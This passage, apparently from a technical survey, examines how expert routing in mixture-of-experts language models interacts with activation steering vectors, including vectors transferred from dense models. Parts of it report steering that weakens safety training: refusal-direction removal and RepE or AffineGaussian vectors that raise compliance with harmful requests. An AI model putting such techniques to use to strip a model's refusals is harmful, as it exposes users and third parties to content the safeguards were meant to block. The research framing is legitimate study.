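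Moving the routing towards an expert for words about time, such as "before" and "after", raised the probability of such words by a median of 321 per cent over 44 prompts. The probability rose for 98 per cent of the prompts. For an expert linked to geographical words, the median increase was 56 per cent over 39 prompts. Blocking the time expert lowered the probability of its words by 33.7 per cent, while blocking a random expert changed nothing. The main models select experts by their angle to the hidden state rather than with a linear router, but a version with a linear router could also be steered.

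In such a model, routing is almost the same as adding a vector. Each expert writes along one fixed direction, so selecting it adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream. The experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B are full feed-forward networks whose output direction can vary with the input. Routing can control word choice in the small models with single-direction experts, but the paper does not claim that the results extend to models with billions of parameters.

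### What routing can do and what a steering vector uses

Forcing a path shows that a certain change of experts is enough to change behaviour, but a steering vector may never cause that change. Two simple measurements would give a first indication of whether it does. At the first router it reaches, the vector raises expert j's logit by about αRⱼ·v. A researcher can compare this rise, relative to the shifts of the other experts, with the bias of 8 that forces a path. She can also count how often the steered run selects the path's experts. If a steering vector for religion rarely selects the religion path, the results for that path provide little evidence about how the vector works.

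Forcing a model to use certain experts also doesn't show that it relies on them when it routes normally. Athmaram and colleagues tested this by removing a religion expert that the model had selected itself. The probability of religion words fell by 0.26 percentage points more than when they removed a comparison expert, with an interval from 0.62 points more to 0.04 points less. Because the interval includes zero, the result isn't evidence that the model needed the religion expert, though other experts may have compensated for its absence.

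The experts' inputs also stay the same only at the first edited layer, here layer 16. In the other 15 steered layers, part of the effect passes through changed expert inputs and through attention.

A forced path creates a kind of steering vector because it shifts the hidden state. A researcher could record the average shift after layer 31 and add it to an otherwise unmodified model with the routing frozen. If religion words became as probable as they were under the forced path, the chosen experts would matter mainly because they produce that shift.

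Changing only the last layer's router avoids this problem because no experts come after that layer. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) updated the final router of Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b and left every expert and every other router unchanged. This affected how often the models solved a competition mathematics problem at least once in several attempts. Routing can change behaviour even when the experts' inputs stay the same for a given text, although training a router is a different intervention from steering.

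Other studies have copied routing from one natural run to another, which avoids extreme gate weights. In *RouteVerify*, Du, Rossi and Hu (2026) gave nine MoE models part of a solution and asked whether the latest step was correct. While a model processed one solution, they replaced its router logits with those from another. When they copied the logits at every layer from the matching solution with the opposite label, the verdict changed in 6 to 23 per cent of cases. Random changes of the same size changed it in 3 to 11 per cent.

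The new verdicts rarely depended on whether the copied routing came from a correct or an erroneous step. Du and colleagues found a clear difference in only one of the nine models, gpt-oss-20b, where routing from an erroneous step pushed the model towards "incorrect" more than routing from a correct step did. Yet simple classifiers could distinguish correct from erroneous steps by their router logits in all eight models tested this way. When the researchers instead copied the hidden state at a single layer, the verdict depended on the correctness of the source step in eight of the nine models. This shows that their test could detect such a dependence, but it does not measure routing against computation, because a hidden state carries more information than a set of logits.

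Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation*, come closer to that comparison. They changed the context by adding a demonstration to the question, then split the resulting change in each MoE layer into a routing part, caused by different gates acting on the same content, and a content part, caused by different content. On medical questions, the routing part moved the outputs of three models by less than half as much as the full change of context, and random noise of the same size as the routing part had largely the same effect. The effect of the content part depended strongly on its direction. This suggests that expert computation carries the useful information, at least when the change comes from the context.

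Changed routing can still account for a substantial share of an effect. Gu (2026), in *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It*, used four runs to estimate how much of the damage from storing a model's attention cache at low numerical precision came through changed routing. In OLMoE the share was about 31 per cent, and a repetition planned in advance gave 23 per cent. Rounding errors, unlike steering vectors, have no intended direction, so the share could be quite different for steering.

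Copying the routing from a steered run into an unsteered one would test the routing changes that the steering vector itself causes. The researcher would not have to guess which experts matter, and their routing weights would be no larger than they are under steering.

Suppose an unsteered model is given the routing that a formality vector produces. If the model then prefers formal replies, and routing from a matched random vector does not have the same effect, the formality vector's routing is sufficient on its own to produce the preference. If the preference does not change, but a forced path can produce it, then routing can make the model more formal, but this vector's routing does not do so on its own. The newly selected experts might still contribute in combination with the shifted inputs.

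## What the answers mean for steering vectors from dense models

Steering can transfer from dense models to MoE models in two ways. In method transfer, researchers use the same method but compute a new vector from the MoE model's own hidden states. In vector transfer, they add a vector computed in a dense model to the MoE model, either unchanged or after converting it with a learned map. All the steering-vector studies described so far used method transfer. Their results may not hold for vector transfer, because a dense model has no routing that could affect its vectors.

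### Reusing the method

Marbut and colleagues needed only minor changes to the code that Arditi and colleagues had published for dense models. Their success rates are similar to those they cite for the original method, which are above 75 per cent.

Advice about which kind of vector to use may transfer less well. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They tested a continuous range of directions, where Σ describes how the examples vary within each set and I is the identity matrix:

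w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), rescaled to length 1

A large λ gives the ordinary difference of means, and a small λ gives something close to linear discriminant analysis. Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions at steering strengths that changed predictions on neutral text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that steered best was closer to the difference of means than the direction that detected the concept best.

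Zhang and colleagues found that, in their MoE models, the discriminant steered better on average than the difference of means in all three tasks. The architecture may not explain this advantage, because they protected the routing and chose each steering strength by its success rate without equalising side effects. Still, the result is a reason to retest the choice of vector when adapting a recipe from dense models.

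### Maps between activation spaces

Hidden states in different models usually have different sizes, and even states of equal size can encode the same feature in different directions. To convert between them, a researcher runs the same texts through both models, records the states at the same tokens and fits a matrix W and an offset b:

h_target ≈ W h_source + b

A steering vector v is a difference between two states, so the offset cancels and the converted vector is Wv. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) adds the offset anyway, which gives every converted vector the same extra component.

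Such maps have worked between dense models of the same family. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used one to transfer steering vectors for the reply's language from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted its map to the weights that turn hidden states into word scores, and steered Llama 3 8B with vectors from smaller Llama models. A map may be unnecessary if two models have the same shape and a common origin. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) swapped vectors directly between base, instruction-tuned and math versions of Qwen2.5, and most swaps kept part of the benefit.

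Transfer between families is less dependable. Sadeghi and Becker found that a converted probe kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. The converted difference of means kept a smaller share of its steering effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, although only three gave a clear result by criteria fixed in advance. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) reports that refusal vectors converted for Llama-3.2-1B succeeded 44.3 per cent of the time for vectors from Qwen2.5-7B and 6.1 per cent for those from Gemma-2-2B. Llama-3.2-1B is dense, so routing cannot explain the low rate.

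### A dense model's vector in two MoE models

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) appears to contain the only published test of a dense model's vector in an MoE model. The vector comes from Qwen3-1.7B and shortens that model's reasoning on mathematics problems, mainly by making it recheck its work less often. To build the vector, Vitenko took hidden states from 35 points just before the model began a check. A trained network described each state in words, including a prediction of the model's next step. Vitenko changed that prediction from a check to an ordinary continuation, and another network turned the original and edited descriptions back into hidden states. The vector is the average difference between the two sets of states.

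Vitenko converted this vector for three larger models and added it at a single layer about 70 per cent of the way through each one, only at paragraph breaks in the reasoning. A strength of 1 means that the added vector is as long as the hidden state itself. The savings are for 400 questions from the MATH test set:

| Model | Type | Strength | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy (points) | Change on competition problems (points) |
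|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (source) | dense | 1.00 | 30.2% | −2.1 | −7.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | dense | 0.75 | 31.9% | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoE | 0.75 | 30.2% | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | MoE | 1.50 | 35.1% | −0.8 | −5.6 |

Random vectors sent through the same maps made the answers 3.5 to 7.2 per cent longer, so the savings came from the vector's direction, not from the maps. The savings are similar partly because Vitenko chose each strength to roughly match the source model's saving on development questions. Qwen3-30B-A3B also needed the same strength as the dense 8B model and lost little accuracy on the 400 questions, which is more informative than the similar savings.

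On ordinary text, a linear map from the 1.7B model accounted for 50 per cent of the variation in the states of Qwen3-30B-A3B and 44 per cent in those of the 8B model. The fit gives no sign that an MoE model's states are harder to describe with a single matrix because many different combinations of experts produce them.

The experiment measures only the total effect, but the strengths suggest that the vector changed some routing. If it is perpendicular to the hidden state, a strength of 0.75 reduces the cosine similarity between the clean and steered states to 0.80, and a strength of 1.5 reduces it to 0.55. Later routers would then receive quite different inputs at those tokens, though the change might lie mostly in directions that don't affect their choice of experts. Any damage from rerouting would be limited, because paragraph breaks were only about 3 to 5 per cent of the tokens in the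 source model, and only 13 of the 48 routers in Qwen3-30B-A3B come after the steered layer. The result therefore shows that a dense vector can work with free routing, but it is weak evidence about stronger interventions at every token and many layers.

### Three cases and their remedies

What a vector from a dense model can do in an MoE model depends on the part that routing plays in the behaviour:

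| | Routing contributes little | Routing opposes the effect | Routing carries the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen run | close to the steered run | stronger than the steered run | close to the clean run |
| Transplanted run | close to the clean run | at or below the clean run | close to the steered run |
| Response to strength | gradual rise, then general damage | early fall as tokens change experts | little change until tokens change experts |
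| What a dense vector keeps | its whole effect | its effect on the experts' inputs, hidden by rerouting | only chance effects on the router |
| What it lacks | nothing related to routing | protection against rerouting | a component that selects the right experts |
| Remedy | none beyond tuning the strength | lock the routing or project the vector | recompute the vector in the MoE model or act on the router |

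The two rows on the runs follow from the definitions of the cases. The other rows are inferences, because nobody appears to have published all four runs for any steering vector, including those from dense models. The frozen-routing result on Mixtral fits the middle column, but those vectors came from method transfer. A single vector can also move between columns as its strength increases.

When routing changes work against the steering effect, projection takes less compute than locking because it doesn't need a second, unsteered pass. Unlike locking, though, it doesn't prevent steering from changing the routing in later layers.

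The inference is least certain when steering works by changing routing. A dense-model vector added unchanged would select suitable experts only by chance. A converted vector might do better, because the map that converts it is fitted to hidden states that already contain the selected experts' outputs. The map could restore some of the component that affects routing.

Besides the main vector, Vitenko built two difference-of-means vectors for Qwen3-30B-A3B that would allow a direct test. One was computed from the MoE model's own states, and the other was converted from the 1.7B model. Multiplying each by the weights of the next router would show whether they favour the same experts. If freezing the routing weakened the effect of the MoE model's own vector more than that of the converted one, this would suggest that computing the vector in the MoE model adds a routing component that the dense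 vector lacks.

### MoE models built from dense ones

Some developers build an MoE model from a trained dense model, a process called upcycling. In the standard recipe, as *Sparse Upcycling* (2022) describes it, they copy the dense model's feed-forward network into every expert and then continue training. The experts gradually diverge because the router sends them different tokens.

Such a model could tolerate changed routing better than one trained from scratch. Let E be the original network and let Dᵢ(x) = Eᵢ(x) − E(x) be the amount by which expert i has diverged from it. If the gate weights sum to 1, the experts' combined output is:

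Σ gᵢEᵢ(x) = E(x) + Σ gᵢDᵢ(x)

At the start every Dᵢ is zero, so the output is the same whichever experts run, and the model responds to a steering vector exactly as its dense parent does. As training continues, routing can affect the output only through the differences Dᵢ. Under OLMoE's rule, where the weights sum to less than 1, routing would affect the output even with identical experts, because it changes the output's size.

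The earlier example with two experts shows how the tolerance disappears. Suppose expert 2 starts as a copy of expert 1 and moves towards its final form, with d as the fraction of the way it has gone. The vector still switches the token from expert 1 to expert 2:

| d | Effect at frozen routing | Effect of transplanted routing | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.3 | 0 | +1.3 |
| 0.5 | +1.3 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
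| 1 | +1.3 | −1.2 | −0.5 |

The same vector goes from helpful to harmful when d passes about 0.72, although its effect at frozen routing never changes.

Copying does not protect against routing changes when each expert is only a slice of the dense network. *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes a layer with two copies of each half of the network, where the router must select one copy of each half to reproduce the dense model. Steering changes nothing if it swaps one copy of the second half for the other, but if it swaps in another copy of the first half, the layer computes the first half twice and omits the second.

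Developers also have reasons to make the copies differ. *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) reports an analysis of Skywork-MoE in which the experts of upcycled models became less alike during training, and models with more similar experts tended to perform worse. According to *SPRI* (2026), recent methods add noise to the copies or partly reinitialise them. Javat and Kazakov, for example, gave each weight in their routed experts a 55% chance of being replaced by a random value before training. Developers may therefore be trying to avoid the models most likely to tolerate rerouting.

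Nobody appears to have tested a dense model's steering vector in the MoE model built from it. The experiment would be unusually clean because upcycling usually preserves the hidden state's size and the number of layers, so the vector could be used without mapping it into a different space. A researcher could perform all four runs at several points during training and measure how much the experts' outputs differ on the same inputs. If the explanation is right, the effect of transplanted routing should start at zero and grow as the experts diverge.

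Further training also changes attention and the hidden states, which could weaken the vector for reasons unrelated to routing. Researchers could measure this effect by continuing to train the dense parent on the same data and testing the vector there too. It would also help to compare upcycled models with models trained from scratch. *Drop-Upcycling* (2025) trained suitable models of both kinds, with eight experts and k equal to 2.

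A simpler way to test tolerance to wrong routing is to disturb the routers directly, without a steering vector. *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021) did this to a trained image model and measured its accuracy. The model tolerated wrong routing at most intermediate layers when only one layer was disturbed, but its performance fell quickly when errors accumulated over several layers. Repeating this test on upcycled and from-scratch language models would show whether copied experts are easier to exchange. The image result also fits the earlier suggestion that rerouting does more harm when vectors are added at many layers.

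### Do shared experts protect steering?

Shared experts may be another source of tolerance, because the router cannot replace them. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that they act as a bypass, based on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where RepE with free routing reached 33.5 per cent compliance with harmful requests, the highest rate among the six models. Yet protecting the routing also helped most in this model, raising the rate from 13.5 to 77.5 per cent. If the shared experts had already preserved most of the effect, protection should have added less.

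The two figures come from different vectors. RepE produced the 33.5 per cent and AffineGaussian the other two. With AffineGaussian and free routing, the advantage of DeepSeek-V2-Lite disappears:

| Model | RepE: gain in compliance (points) | RepE: change in MMLU (points) | AffineGaussian, free routing: gain in compliance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 25.0 | −2.2 | 5.0 |
| Phi-mini-MoE | 16.5 | −6.2 | 11.0 |
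| Mixtral 8x7B | 7.5 | −3.5 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5.0 | −19.3 | 4.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.5 | −28.1 | 3.0 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2.0 | −13.2 | 3.0 |

Another possible explanation is that RepE's recommended setting suited some models better than others. RepE worked best in the three models whose general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, it damaged least, and two of them have no shared experts. The hypothesis could still explain the small loss in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, since shared experts might protect general knowledge too. But RepE didn't improve truthfulness at all in that model, though it added 0.5 to 4 points in each of the other five.

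A large gain from protection does not rule the hypothesis out either. Suppose the shared experts contribute s to a behaviour score, and the routed experts contribute r with their original routing and r′ after rerouting. The effect is s + r with protection and s + r′ without it, so the gain is r − r′ and doesn't depend on s. If the gain is measured in success rates instead, it could be large even when the routed experts recover only a little, provided the shared experts already bring many requests close to the point where the model complies.

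Zhang and colleagues warn against drawing a causal conclusion from the only model in their study with shared experts. Upcycled models would allow a fairer comparison. Javat and Kazakov started their shared expert as an exact copy of the dense network, so it would initially respond to the dense model's vector as that network does. A researcher could build pairs of models from the same dense model, with and without a shared expert but with equal active parameters, and compare how much of the steering effect each keeps when the vector changes the routing.

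### When steering fails for other reasons

Steering often fails in dense models, where routing cannot be the cause because there is none. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined 36 behaviours in the dense model Llama-2-7B-Chat. Earlier work had found that steering worked well for some of these behaviours and poorly for others, so Braun looked for properties of the training examples that predict success.

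Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two sets were well separated along the steering vector. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Changing the form of the prompts produced vectors that pointed in different directions but performed about equally well. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one form tended to be hard to steer with the others.

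Both properties are easy to measure in an MoE model before anyone examines its routers. If the paired differences for formality point in many directions, routing isn't needed to explain a weak steering effect. The same measurements could also show whether routing affected steering indirectly. If the differences agree more closely among pairs of texts that use the same experts than among pairs that don't, routing may have made the vector less consistent before any steering.

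Converted vectors can fail at more points. A researcher should first check that the vector works in its own dense model, then that the converted version works in another dense model, as Vitenko did with Qwen3-8B. If it fails there, the map or the vector is a more likely cause than routing. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found weaker effects across models for ten animal and emotion traits, and attributes this to model-specific components of the vectors. Routing becomes a plausible cause only if the vector passes both checks and fails in the MoE model, and even then the reason may be that the MoE model represents the behaviour differently.

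Freezing the routing in the failed run, with the controls described earlier, directly tests whether rerouting suppressed the steering effect. If the effect does not return, rerouting probably wasn't the cause, and locking the routing or projecting the vector is unlikely to help. The vector may still lack a component that would select the right experts, so recomputing it in the MoE model is a sensible next step.
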